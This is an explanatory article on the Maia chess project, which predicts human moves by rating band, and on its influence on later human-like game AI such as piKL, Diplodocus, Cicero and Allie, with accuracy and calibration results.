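# How Ashton Anderson's Maia Chess Project Influenced Later Human-Like Game AI

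## Predicting the human move instead of the best move: what Maia did

Maia is a chess program that predicts the move a player of a given rating will make. Ashton Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, built it with Reid McIlroy-Young, Siddhartha Sen and Jon Kleinberg, and they published it in 2020. The team wanted to model the moves that beginners and club players make, including their mistakes, rather than build a stronger player, because computers had outplayed every human at chess since about 2005.

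Most modern game programs use a neural network with two outputs: a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value function, which estimates how the game will end. A program can pick its move straight from the policy or first look ahead with tree search, usually Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, used MCTS in AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go. Each pass of the search follows one path down a tree of possible continuations. At each step, it adds a bonus to the average result found so far beyond each move and takes the move with the highest total. The bonus is proportional to the policy's probability for the move and shrinks each time the search visits that move. When the search reaches a new position, the program evaluates it and updates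 the averages along the path. After many passes, the program plays the move it visited most.

A policy can be trained by imitation learning, which teaches it to reproduce moves people made in recorded games, or by self-play, which uses only games the system plays against itself. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned chess by self-play from random starting parameters and overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, after four hours of training, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of the same design.

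An Elo rating measures playing strength, and the gap between two ratings predicts the average score between the players. A player rated *d* points higher should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half, so a 200-point lead predicts an average score of about 0.76. Lichess, the free chess site whose games Maia learned from, uses a successor to Elo called Glicko-2. The average rating there was 1525 when the team wrote, and one player in ten was rated above 2000.

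### Does a weakened engine play like a weaker person?

Chess sites have long needed opponents that ordinary people can beat. They usually limit how far ahead a strong engine can look, and Lichess offered eight such levels. This method can produce opponents of almost any strength, but McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, asked whether these opponents also play like people of the same strength. Chess players suspected that they did not, but the team could find no quantitative evidence either way.

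A bot can match a player's strength without playing the same moves. Imagine two bots that each score 50 points from 100 games against people rated 1300. One copies a very strong engine but occasionally plays a random legal move. It might find a six-move mating attack, then leave its queen hanging in a quiet position where no person would. The other loses because it grabs a pawn and overlooks the knight fork that follows, a mistake many 1300-rated players also make. In positions from real 1300-rated games, the second bot would pick the person's move far more often, especially where the person made a mistake.

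Maia was designed to predict the moves people play. It was evaluated on move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's top move is the move the person played.

The Maia team built the test from Lichess games of December 2019, a month they kept out of training. They sorted the games into nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and used only games between players in the same band. From each band they drew 10,000 games, leaving out the fastest formats. They then removed the first 10 ply of every game (a ply is one move by one player), since many people know their openings by heart. They also removed every move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock, since players short of time may move almost at random. This left about 500,000 positions per band.

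A model is unlikely to score near 100% on such a test. It predicts only one move for a given position, but players of different levels choose different moves, and even the same person may choose differently on another day. Memorizing past games also helps little, because most positions in real games occur only once.

The team ran Stockfish at 15 depth limits, and it matched 33 to 41% of human moves. Every version, even the one limited to depth 1, predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. About the strongest version available was the best at predicting even a fairly weak player, although it plays far better than such a player. CSSLab (2020), Anderson's research group, described the weakened engine's play as "regular Stockfish chess with a lot of noise mixed in".

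Stopping Leela's self-play training early is another way to weaken the engine. The team tested eight snapshots of differing strength. The best matched 46% of human moves, but the snapshots' accuracy either stayed nearly flat or changed slightly in one direction as player ratings rose. One middling snapshot matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

Maia's networks, each trained on games from a single rating band, predicted human moves more accurately and also behaved differently. The table shows the band on which each selected model was most accurate.

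| Model | Best band | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weak snapshot (1000) | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, middling snapshot (2700) | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela, strong snapshot (3200) | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
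| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

*The numbers after Leela are its internal ratings, which do not compare with Lichess ratings.*

The second column matters as much as the third. Maia's curves peak near the training band and fall away on both sides. If a model scored well only by learning what nearly everyone does, such as recapturing a piece, its curve would not be expected to peak at any particular level. CSSLab concluded from the peaks that weaker players err in partly regular ways. If they played a mixture of good moves and random blunders, and simply blundered more often than stronger players, their errors would be unpredictable, and a model trained on 1100-rated games would have no special advantage in predicting 1100-rated players. Maia predicted the exact move more than a quarter of the time even when the player blundered outright, such as by leaving a queen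 to be taken.

Only a modest part of what each Maia network predicts is specific to a skill level, however. Any two of the networks the team compared chose the same move in 65 to 79% of positions, so most of what one predicts holds for club players in general. Each network's accuracy also tends to peak one rating band above the band it was trained on. Still, the link between training level and accuracy held up on new data. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from largely the same group, tested the old networks on a fresh set of games. Maia 1100's accuracy fell from 51.5% on the weakest group of players to 45.9% on the strongest, while Maia 1900's rose from 48.5% to 53.2%. By contrast, every Stockfish and Leela version tested matched players' moves more often as the players' skill increased.

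### Nine networks, twelve ply of history, no search

The team built Maia by keeping Leela's general architecture, at a small size, and training it on human games instead of self-play games. They trained nine separate networks, one per rating band, on 12 million games each. The policy learned to predict the move the person made, and the value function learned to predict who won. A much larger network was only slightly more accurate and needed far more computing.

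Two design choices made a large difference. One was giving the model the 12 ply before the position, six moves by each side, which added about 3 percentage points to its accuracy. Earlier researchers had sometimes left out this history on purpose. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, expected that it might improve prediction but worried that their network would learn to play near the last few stones instead of learning to judge the position. They wanted a program that understood Go, whereas a model of human play should capture such habits.

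The other choice was to leave out tree search, based on a finding that later work disputes. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared their networks playing straight from the policy with the same networks running 10 rollouts, or passes, of MCTS. Accuracy was 5 to 10 points higher without search, and they reported that increasing the number of rollouts did not affect performance. The finished Maia therefore plays the policy's top move without calculating ahead.

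That result applies to the specific searches and settings tested. The team reported varying the number of rollouts, but not the constant that sets the weight of the policy's bonus relative to the value estimates. The higher this constant, the closer the search stays to the moves people play, rather than those the value function rates highly. Jacob, Wu and colleagues varied it on the same Maia networks in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) and found settings at which search improved the predictions.

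Always choosing the most likely move also affects the network's playing strength. If six of ten people find the sensible move in a position and the other four go wrong in four different ways, the network plays the sensible move and avoids all four mistakes. CSSLab's public code repository, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, carries a warning that the models are stronger than the ratings they were trained on. Jacob and colleagues looked at the Maia bots' Lichess records and found this true only at the bottom of the range. The weakest Maia appeared to outplay the people it imitated, while Maia 1900 fell clearly short of its target group except in the fastest games. Training on games from the next rating level up improved the network by much less than the gap between human players at those levels. Although Maia was the best available predictor of human moves at these levels, its playing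 strength was a rather unreliable guide to theirs.

### What was already there, and what Maia added

Training a network to imitate human moves was an established technique by 2020, especially in Go. In 2014, Clark and Storkey's networks predicted 41.1% and 44.4% of expert moves on two collections of games. In the same month, Maddison, Huang and colleagues reached 55% in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, and AlphaGo's imitation network later reached 57.0%. These researchers used imitation to build strong programs. For AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues started with the imitation network, then trained a copy of it through self-play to win games rather than predict moves.

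Researchers had taken a similar approach to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances and write their orders in secret. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a policy called DipNet on more than 150,000 human games. It correctly predicted 61.3% of orders to single units when given the player's preceding orders for that turn, and 23.5% of complete sets of orders. They too then trained with self-play.

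Maia's attention to skill also had precedents. Maddison and colleagues fed the player's rank into their Go network so that they could train on weaker players' games without ending up with a weak program. When the rank was set to 9 dan, the network won 67.9% of games against a fixed opponent, compared with 49.2% at 1 dan. In chess, Kenneth Regan had built a statistical model that the international chess federation uses against cheating. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) explains that the model converts an engine's evaluations of the leading moves into the probability that a player of a given skill finds the engine's first choice. Maia learned directly from the moves people played instead of starting from an engine's evaluations.

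So the claim for Maia's originality has to be fairly narrow. Maddison and colleagues checked their rank setting by counting wins. The Maia team made each rating band a separate target and tested whether the model for a band predicted that band's players best. They also described a test that others could repeat, and others have since done so. An outside paper, *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025), took Maia as the state of the art to beat. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduced Maia-3, treats move-matching accuracy as the standard measure for the task.

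The public release probably mattered as much as either. The repository holds all nine networks, the training code and instructions for rebuilding the test set, under an open licence. The networks come as weight files for Leela's software, and users turn off search by limiting the software to one position per move. Anyone can test the no-search finding by raising that limit. The files also include the value function that search requires, though Maia does not need it to choose a move.

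### Kinds of influence

A citation alone is weak evidence of how one piece of research influenced another. Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, labelled 1,969 citations in papers on language processing by purpose. Just over half only supplied background. Citations were nearly always essential to understanding the new work when it used the cited paper's data or methods, but only about a quarter of the time when it drew a comparison. Their scheme has seven classes, but a coarser one is enough for Maia.

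*Reuse of the networks* means that a later system runs Maia's trained weights. Jacob and colleagues did this when they put the 1100, 1500 and 1900 networks inside a tree search.

*Use as a baseline or test* means measuring one's own model against Maia or adopting the 2020 procedure. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) did both for their chess program Allie in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. They dropped the same opening and hurried moves as the 2020 procedure, and they compared Allie with Maia*, a baseline that uses the original Maia network closest to the player's rating, such as Maia 1500 for a game at 1480.

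*Citation as motivation* means that a paper cites Maia to show that a problem exists or deserves work, but the new system uses no part of Maia. A paper can have this link to Maia alongside others. Jacob and colleagues, for example, also cite Maia in their introduction as evidence that self-play produces policies unlike human play. Motivation is the weakest of these links and the hardest to check, because the later system might have been the same without Maia.

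## Planning that stays close to human play: piKL, Diplodocus and Cicero

Maia picks its moves without looking ahead, because its makers found that tree search made its predictions worse. In 2021 Jacob and colleagues, a team from Meta AI, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, put Maia's own networks inside a tree search and got better predictions. They wanted programs that play both strongly and like people. Networks trained only to imitate expert games tend to play worse than the experts, while self-play had produced strong programs that people struggled to understand or cooperate with. The team's method planned ahead but penalized every departure from the way people usually play. They called the Diplomacy version piKL, and Meta later built it into two further Diplomacy programs, Diplodocus and Cicero.

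### Putting search back into Maia

The team ran Maia 1100, 1500 and 1900 with 50 passes of search per position, at five settings of c_puct, the constant that weights the policy's bonus. As in the 2020 test, they left out opening and hurried moves. They ran the same search in Go with their own network. The table gives the percentage of human moves each version matched.

| Network | No search | c_puct 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
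|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go, professional games | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

*Each Maia network predicts players from its own training band. Standard errors are about 0.1 or less.*

At the best setting, accuracy rose by 0.2 points for the 1100 group, 0.5 for the 1500 group and 1.1 for the 1900 group. The 0.2-point gain is small enough to doubt, but the 1.1-point gain is larger than the 0.8-point gap between Maia 1500 and Maia 1900 when each predicts its own players. Search also improved the probabilities that the 1500 and 1900 networks gave to the moves people chose, so it helped with more than picking the top move.

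The right-hand column helps explain the conflict with McIlroy-Young and colleagues, whose accuracy fell when they added search. At a c_puct of 0.5, the search follows the value function more freely, and all three Maia networks predict human moves less accurately than they do alone, the weakest network by 3.7 points. Jacob and colleagues attributed the earlier result to the use of a standard engine's parameters, but they did not rerun the 2020 search, and c_puct is not the only setting that could matter. A search also needs a provisional value for moves it has not yet tried. Some programs assume that such a move loses, and others start from the position's running average, while Jacob and colleagues used the average value of the moves already tried. The exact cause of the 2020 drop remains open, but the table shows that search does not have to make predictions of human moves less accurate.

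The same search made the network much stronger. At a c_puct of 2, the setting that best predicted human moves, Maia 1900 with search scored 88% over 1,000 games against Maia 1900 without it, a lead of about 350 Elo points. At a c_puct of 1 it scored 92% and still predicted human moves better than the network alone. Maia 1900 plays hundreds of points below the 1900-rated players it imitates, and the team argued that a well-tuned version with search could match them better. They did not test this in games against people, and a lead over another version of the same network may not carry over to human opponents.

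Search helped more as the players got better. The best c_puct also fell, from 5 for the two weaker groups to 2 for the strongest, which let smaller differences in value affect the choice of move. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply, so a model of them gains more from planning. Search also seemed to help more in slower games. For 1900-rated players, it added 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. For 1500-rated players, the gain rose from 0.2 to 0.7 points. But the data include few slow games, and the standard errors for them reach about half a point.

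These numbers also have a simpler possible explanation. Better players and players with more time choose better moves, and search pushes a network towards better moves whether or not people find them by calculating. Each Maia network gained even more from search when predicting players rated above its training band, which fits both explanations.

The team found the same pattern in Go without using a Maia network. They trained an imitation network on about 73,000 professional games and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016, where search raised its accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. They also repeated Maia's comparison with self-play engines and found that three versions of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, matched only about 35 to 43% of the professionals' moves.

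### The price of leaving the anchor

Jacob and colleagues call the policy learned from human games the anchor policy. They measure how far another policy is from it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an anchor τ and a new policy π, this is the sum, over all moves *a*, of π(*a*) × ln(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on moves that are rare under the anchor. It is infinite if π gives any probability to a move that has zero probability under the anchor.

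In Diplomacy, the planner looks for the policy that maximizes

expected reward − λ × KL divergence from the anchor,

where λ (lambda) sets the price of straying. With a very large λ the planner copies people, and with λ at zero it only pursues reward.

Suppose people choose the first of two options 80% of the time and the second 20%, but the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If those rewards stay fixed, the best policy gives each option a probability proportional to its anchor probability, here the human frequency, times e^(reward/λ). At λ = 10 the probabilities are about 0.78 and 0.22, close to the human ones. At λ = 1 they are 0.60 and 0.40, and at λ = 0.5 they are 0.35 and 0.65, which makes the better option more likely than the other.

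At λ = 1, a mixture scores best. Always choosing the better option would earn 1 but incur a penalty of 1.61, for a net score of −0.61. Copying people would earn 0.2 with no penalty. The 60–40 mixture earns 0.40 and incurs a penalty of 0.11, for a net score of about 0.3.

The supplement to the Cicero paper, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), describes λ as the extra reward that multiplies the odds of choosing the better option by e, or about 2.7. The effect of a given λ therefore depends on the size of the rewards in a particular game. A λ of 0.1 holds play close to the anchor in Diplomacy, where scores run from 0 to 1, but would barely restrain a program in a game scored out of 25.

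In tree search with a fixed number of passes, c_puct has a similar role to λ. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) had already shown that this kind of search roughly balances reward against closeness to the starting policy, and that the starting policy's influence weakens as the number of passes grows.

### Diplomacy without messages

Ordinary tree search does not work in Diplomacy, because all seven players reveal their orders at the same moment. The value of an attack depends on whether a neighbour is defending, and the neighbour's best orders depend on how likely the attack is. Jacob and colleagues therefore added the KL penalty to Hedge, an older algorithm that improves a policy over many rounds of simulated choices. They tested the result, piKL-Hedge, on no-press Diplomacy, the version of the game without messages.

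The program looks only one turn ahead. On each turn, an imitation policy proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for every player. In each planning round, the program draws one set per player and uses a value function to work out how well each of a player's options would have done against the orders drawn for the others. Options gain probability if they have done well so far or if people often choose them. Over many rounds, this rule approaches the formula in the example above, with an option's average reward so far in place of a fixed reward. After 512 rounds, the program averages the policies from all the rounds and plays from that average.

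The team proved an upper bound on the final policy's divergence from the anchor, and this bound is inversely proportional to λ. They also proved that in two-player zero-sum games the averaged policies approach an equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing policy once the penalty is counted. The second guarantee does not extend to seven-player Diplomacy, where support for the method comes from experiments.

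In those experiments, one copy of the program played against six copies of the imitation policy, so an even share of the score would have been one seventh, or 14.3%. With λ at 0.1, piKL-Hedge predicted people's orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. Search had improved predictions in chess and Go, but it did not clearly do so here. With λ at 0.001, piKL-Hedge scored 52.7% and predicted people's orders more accurately than the same algorithm without a penalty, which scored 46.5%.

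The penalty for departing from human play raises the score because it applies to every player in the calculation. The program therefore also predicts that its opponents will play like people, and in this test the opponents were imitations of people. The advantage was smaller in a mixed pool of eight programs, some human-like and some not, where piKL-Hedge averaged 32.9% and the best program without a penalty averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7.

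The team also tried the idea in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and share a score of up to 25 points. With λ set to 10, planning predicted human moves about as well as the imitation policy did. When both players used planning, their average score rose from 8.8 to 15.2. Much of the improvement came from avoiding blunders, and the program kept the signalling conventions that people use.

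### Diplodocus and a mixed crowd of opponents

A single λ models all seven players as equally inclined to stick to customary human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, replaced it with a distribution. In each planning round, their program Diplodocus draws a λ for each player from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1. The higher the value, the more the player is assumed to stick to customary play rather than pursue the best result. Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001, so it accounts for other players' human habits while following them only weakly itself. It uses higher values on the first turn, because people vary their openings.

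The other change was in training. An earlier Meta program, DORA, had learned Diplomacy entirely by self-play. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the seven-player version it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself. Many conventions can work in a game of alliances, and nothing in self-play steers a program toward the ones people use. Diplodocus trained much as DORA had, but its planning on every turn included a penalty for departing from a human anchor, which stayed fixed throughout training. Its value function therefore learned how positions turn out when the players are competent and play in a recognizably human way.

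Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Four programs played 50 games each, always against six people who knew that one opponent was a program but not which one. Two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different values of λ, finished first and third by Elo among the 43 participants with at least five games. They averaged 27% and 26% of the score, while the person in second place averaged 25% over 13 games. As the team acknowledged, the results do not show whether Diplodocus is better than the best people, because the standard errors were 4 to 6 percentage points.

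The comparisons between programs are more informative about the method. DORA, which trained purely by self-play, came 32nd with an average score of 13%, which is fairly strong evidence against that approach. BRBot, which trained to beat the imitation policy with nothing keeping its own play close to human play, averaged 23%, too close to Diplodocus for the tournament alone to separate them. The gap was much clearer in a pool of programs, where Diplodocus scored 28 or 29% and BRBot scored 18%. Three expert players also reviewed the tournament games without knowing which program was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest.

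### Cicero and an anchor that depends on the conversation

Cicero plays full Diplomacy, in which players negotiate through private messages before writing their orders. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) kept the piKL objective but changed the anchor to a language model trained on human games to predict a player's orders from both the board and the conversation. A new message can therefore change Cicero's predictions of players' orders.

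The team illustrated this with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is at war with England and proposes a truce. If England agrees and promises to withdraw, Cicero puts the chance of a withdrawal at 85% and starts to pull back too. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and keeps its defences in place. If England agrees but asks Cicero to vacate two territories, Cicero refuses that request because the value function rates the resulting position as too vulnerable.

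At this stage of planning, Cicero uses piKL, rather than a separate lie detector, to predict whether a player will keep a promise. The anchor reflects what the player's messages suggest, and the reward term reflects what the player stands to gain. If breaking a promise would benefit the player enough, piKL predicts that the player may break it. Because conversations are private, Cicero runs this calculation with one other player at a time, using only the messages the two have exchanged.

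Cicero uses a small λ of 0.003 when it chooses its own orders. At that level, the anchor mostly affects choices between orders of similar value, favouring those that fit what Cicero has already told other players. A second language model then writes messages to match the planned orders.

Cicero learned its value function through self-play with a fixed human anchor, as Diplodocus had. Simulating whole conversations during training would have taken too much computation, so the team instead used an anchor that captured how different players' orders tend to go together in human games, since much of that coordination comes from their messages.

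Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league with five-minute negotiation turns. It averaged 25.8% of the score, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The players did not know they were facing a program. Only the complete system took part, including its language models and filters for bad messages, so the league results cannot show how much of the success came from anchored planning.

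### How much of this came from Maia?

Only the chess experiments in this line of work used Maia's networks. For Diplomacy, the Meta researchers trained their anchors on human Diplomacy games. The design of piKL's anchor follows earlier Diplomacy networks, starting with DipNet in 2019, before Maia appeared. The team built Cicero's anchor by further training a general language model on games and messages from the site webDiplomacy.

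The KL penalty was not new either. DeepMind had already used one to train AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II. It penalized the program for departing from a policy learned from people, to help it explore and to keep its strategies varied. Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty while their program was planning a move, and used it to model people better. Another forerunner, according to the Cicero supplement, was a 2019 method by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich that combined self-play with imitation to learn human conventions. Lerer later co-wrote the piKL, Diplodocus and Cicero papers.

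The Diplodocus paper cites no work by the Maia team, and none appears among the 90 references and notes in the Cicero paper and its supplement. The Cicero supplement states that piKL models strong players better than imitation does in games such as chess, but it cites only the piKL paper for this. Maia is therefore linked to Diplodocus and Cicero only through piKL.

Even that indirect link is fairly weak. Jacob and colleagues write that their results with tree search motivated them to develop piKL-Hedge, and the chess half of those results came from Maia's networks. But the Go results did not depend on Maia, and DORA's failures had already given Meta's researchers a reason to keep their Diplomacy programs close to human play. Without Maia, the team would have had to train their own chess network, as they did for Go, and would have had no published accuracy to beat. The chess experiments would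 have been harder to run and less convincing, but it is hard to identify anything in Cicero that would have been different.

The influence on chess is easier to see, and it ran in both directions. By 2024 Anderson's own group accepted that search can improve the accuracy of human move prediction, as Tang and colleagues wrote in the Maia-2 paper. That same year, Jacob returned to human-like chess as a co-author of the Allie paper.

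## Matching a person's strength and pace: Allie

Allie is a chess program that aims to give every opponent an even game while playing like a person. Like Maia, it learns only from human games, but it also predicts how long a person would think about each move and when they would resign. It uses the predicted thinking time to decide how much to search. Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, MIT and Visa Research released a preprint in October 2024 and published the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Two of the five authors, Athul Paul Jacob and Daniel Fried, had worked on Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero, and Jacob had also worked on another, piKL.

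Allie contains none of Maia's networks, but its team used the same source of games, Lichess, and the same main measure, move-matching accuracy. They also kept the filters from the 2020 test and used Maia* as their baseline. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues called human-like play at matched strength "a new objective". In the published version, they changed this to "a different objective" and credited Maia with proposing the goal of a human-aligned chess AI.

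### One network that reads a game as a list of moves

Maia's networks take the board position as input, while Allie takes the list of moves that led to it, much as a language model takes in words. Each move is one token made of its starting and ending squares, such as e2e4, and there are 1,968 possible moves. Allie has to infer from these moves where the pieces stand. Its network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 355 million parameters. The team started from the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained the network on 91 million Lichess blitz games from 2022, in which each player usually has three to five minutes.

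This was enough for Allie to learn the rules. Its top choice was legal in practically every position from human games. In games of random moves, it was legal in 99.9% of positions overall and 96.6% of those where the king was in check.

A single network covers all levels of play, where Maia needs nine. Two tokens at the start of each game give the players' ratings. With a separate token for every possible rating, the network would have few games to learn each one from, and nothing would tell it that 1500 and 1505 are almost the same. Allie instead learns a weak token for a rating of 500 and a strong token for 3000, and blends them. The token for a rating *k* is

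γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, where γ = (3000 − *k*)/2500.

A 1500-rated player gets 60% of the weak token and 40% of the strong one, and a 1505-rated player gets nearly the same mixture.

Allie's network has three outputs: a policy for the next move, the number of seconds a person would think, and a value function. On 884,049 positions from games not used in training, its policy matched 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for Maia* and 53.7% for GPT-3.5, a general OpenAI language model not known to have been trained specifically for chess.

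### Thinking time and resignation

Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.697 with people's actual times, which accounts for just under half of the variation. The predictions tend to be too short. Most blitz moves take under five seconds, so training a network to keep its average error low favors low predictions. Some opponents, however, complained that Allie took a long time over positions with only one reasonable move.

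Allie's policy can choose a resignation token as well as moves. Allie resigns if this token is more likely than every legal move and the value function is below −0.9, where −1 means a certain loss. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the person had resigned and in 0.1% of those where the person played on. The test games supplied about 49 positions each, so the 0.1% rate amounts to roughly one such resignation in every 20 games, although some of these may have come only a move or two before the person resigned.

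These habits may not carry over to other kinds of chess. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) tested Allie while building a chess model that takes written instructions. Allie's resignation predictions had a weighted F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.64 on Lichess games but 0.09 on over-the-board games. Weighted F1 also depends on how common resignations are in each set of games, which may account for part of the drop.

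### More search where people think longer

Allie's tree search relies on a value function learned only from the results of human games. This function predicted results about as well as Stockfish after a search of a million positions. In decisive games between players rated within 10 points of each other, Allie picked the winner from middlegame positions 65.6% of the time, against 62.9% for Stockfish, perhaps partly because it learned which advantages people convert. But it can miss tactics that need calculation. In one position it gave Black a 67% chance of winning, although White had a winning queen sacrifice, which the human player found.

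Search can catch such things, but a fixed amount of it does not fit the way people spend their time. Allie therefore sets the number of rollouts in each position to

rollouts = constant × predicted thinking time in seconds.

Suppose the constant is 10 rollouts per second. An obvious recapture that would take a person one second gets 10 rollouts, and a difficult decision that would take 20 seconds gets 200. The team chose the actual constant so that the average position gets 50 rollouts.

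Longer searches weaken the human policy's influence, so without a correction Allie would drift furthest from human play in the positions where people think hardest. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues scaled the search's c_puct constant by the square root of the number of rollouts, which keeps the penalty for leaving the human policy roughly equal in short and long searches. In the invented case, c_puct would be about 4.5 times as high for the 20-second decision as for the recapture. The team built directly on the piKL paper's finding that a well-tuned search can stay close to human play.

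### Why calibration improved when accuracy hardly did

The team then put four versions of Allie and Maia* on Lichess, where they played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people over several weeks. To measure how evenly matched the games were, the team introduced the skill calibration error. They sorted opponents into groups 200 Elo points wide and used the international chess federation's tables to work out each program's performance rating against each group. The error is the gap, in either direction, between that rating and the group's average rating. A program that scores 50% has a performance rating equal to the group's average, so its error is zero. A program that scores 75% against a group averaging 1500 has a performance rating of 1693, so its error is 193.

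| Program | Move-matching accuracy | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia* | 51.6% | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 55.7% | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, top move, always set to 2500 | not reported | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 55.9% | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
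| Allie, adaptive search | 55.9% | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

*Errors and performance ratings are in Elo points.*

Without search, Allie predicted moves much better than Maia* but was hardly better at matching its opponents' strength. Adaptive search raised Allie's performance against 2500-rated players by 392 rating points, while increasing its move-prediction accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

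The two measures can diverge like this because move-matching accuracy counts every position equally, while one bad move can decide a game. Suppose a program matches 22 of a strong player's 40 moves. It may still play at the right level if its other 18 moves are all sensible alternatives, but it will probably lose if one of them gives up a rook. Search may replace that losing move with a sound one that the person didn't play, which changes the result but leaves the accuracy at 22 out of 40. Adaptive search did make Allie's predictions more accurate, but only for games rated about 2300 and above, which can't be seen from the average.

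The accuracy test also counts only the policy's top move, while in the games Allie without search chose moves at random according to the policy's probabilities, so it sometimes played unlikely ones. This can explain only part of its weakness, because the version that always played the top move for a 2500-rated player still performed at 2260 against such players.

Fixed and adaptive search used the same average number of rollouts, so comparing them is the best test of whether following human thinking time helps. The published results favour adaptive search but give no margins of error for calibration. If the games were spread evenly, each program played about 190 against each group, and chance alone could shift a performance rating by about 25 points. The difference between mean errors of 49 and 80 could be partly due to chance. The 210-point difference against 2500-rated players is harder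 to explain that way, unless very few of the games were at that level.

Search did not help at every skill level. Against 1100-rated players, Allie with adaptive search played almost 100 rating points too strongly, while the version without search was only 34 points off. Jacob and colleagues had likewise found that search helped predictions least for the weakest players they tested.

### Was Maia* a fair baseline?

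Maia has no network for players rated above 1999, so Maia* still runs Maia 1900 against a 2500-rated opponent. Its mean error of 146 therefore includes several groups of players that its makers never trained it to match. But the missing levels explain less of that error than they seem to, because Allie without search learned from players of all levels and still performed no better than Maia* against 2500-rated opponents.

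Allie's lead in accuracy also holds on a test set better suited to Maia. Maia's training games date from 2017 to 2019, whereas Allie trained on games from 2022, the same year as its test games. Siu and Istead reran both models and got slightly different figures, 50.4% for Maia* and 56.4% for Allie without search. On the Maia team's test set from December 2019, which includes slower games and fits Maia's training period and range much better, Allie led by the same six points, 57.2% to 51.2%. When they added unofficial Maia networks to the nine official ones, Maia* gained 0.3 points on a sample of Lichess positions and 1.8 points on over-the-board games.

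Allie's greater size and larger training set probably contribute to its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the public Maia networks are much smaller. Cutting Allie to 124 million parameters, about a third of its full size, lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points, and halving the training data lowered it by 1.0. Either version would still be more accurate than Maia*. But each Maia network was trained on 12 million games and Allie on 91 million, and the team did not train a Maia-style network of Allie's size on Allie's games, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from treating a game as a sequence of moves. Anderson's group later returned to a board-based design for Maia-3, which reached 57.1% accuracy on Allie's test set, according to *Chessformer*.

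The evidence that Allie feels more human to play against is weaker. In a voluntary survey after the games, 28.9% of respondents strongly agreed that Allie played like a human, compared with 24.8% for Maia*. For enjoyment of the game, the figures were 38.6% and 27.5%. But all the players knew they were facing a bot, which may have affected what they noticed. Many complained of blunders late in the game, for example, although Allie's move predictions were most accurate there. The team suggested a Turing test in which players would not know whether their opponent was a person.

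All the games in the study were blitz, so the calibration results may not hold when people have longer to think. Allie 2.0, a later version, supports every time control.

### Did Maia* have the earlier moves?

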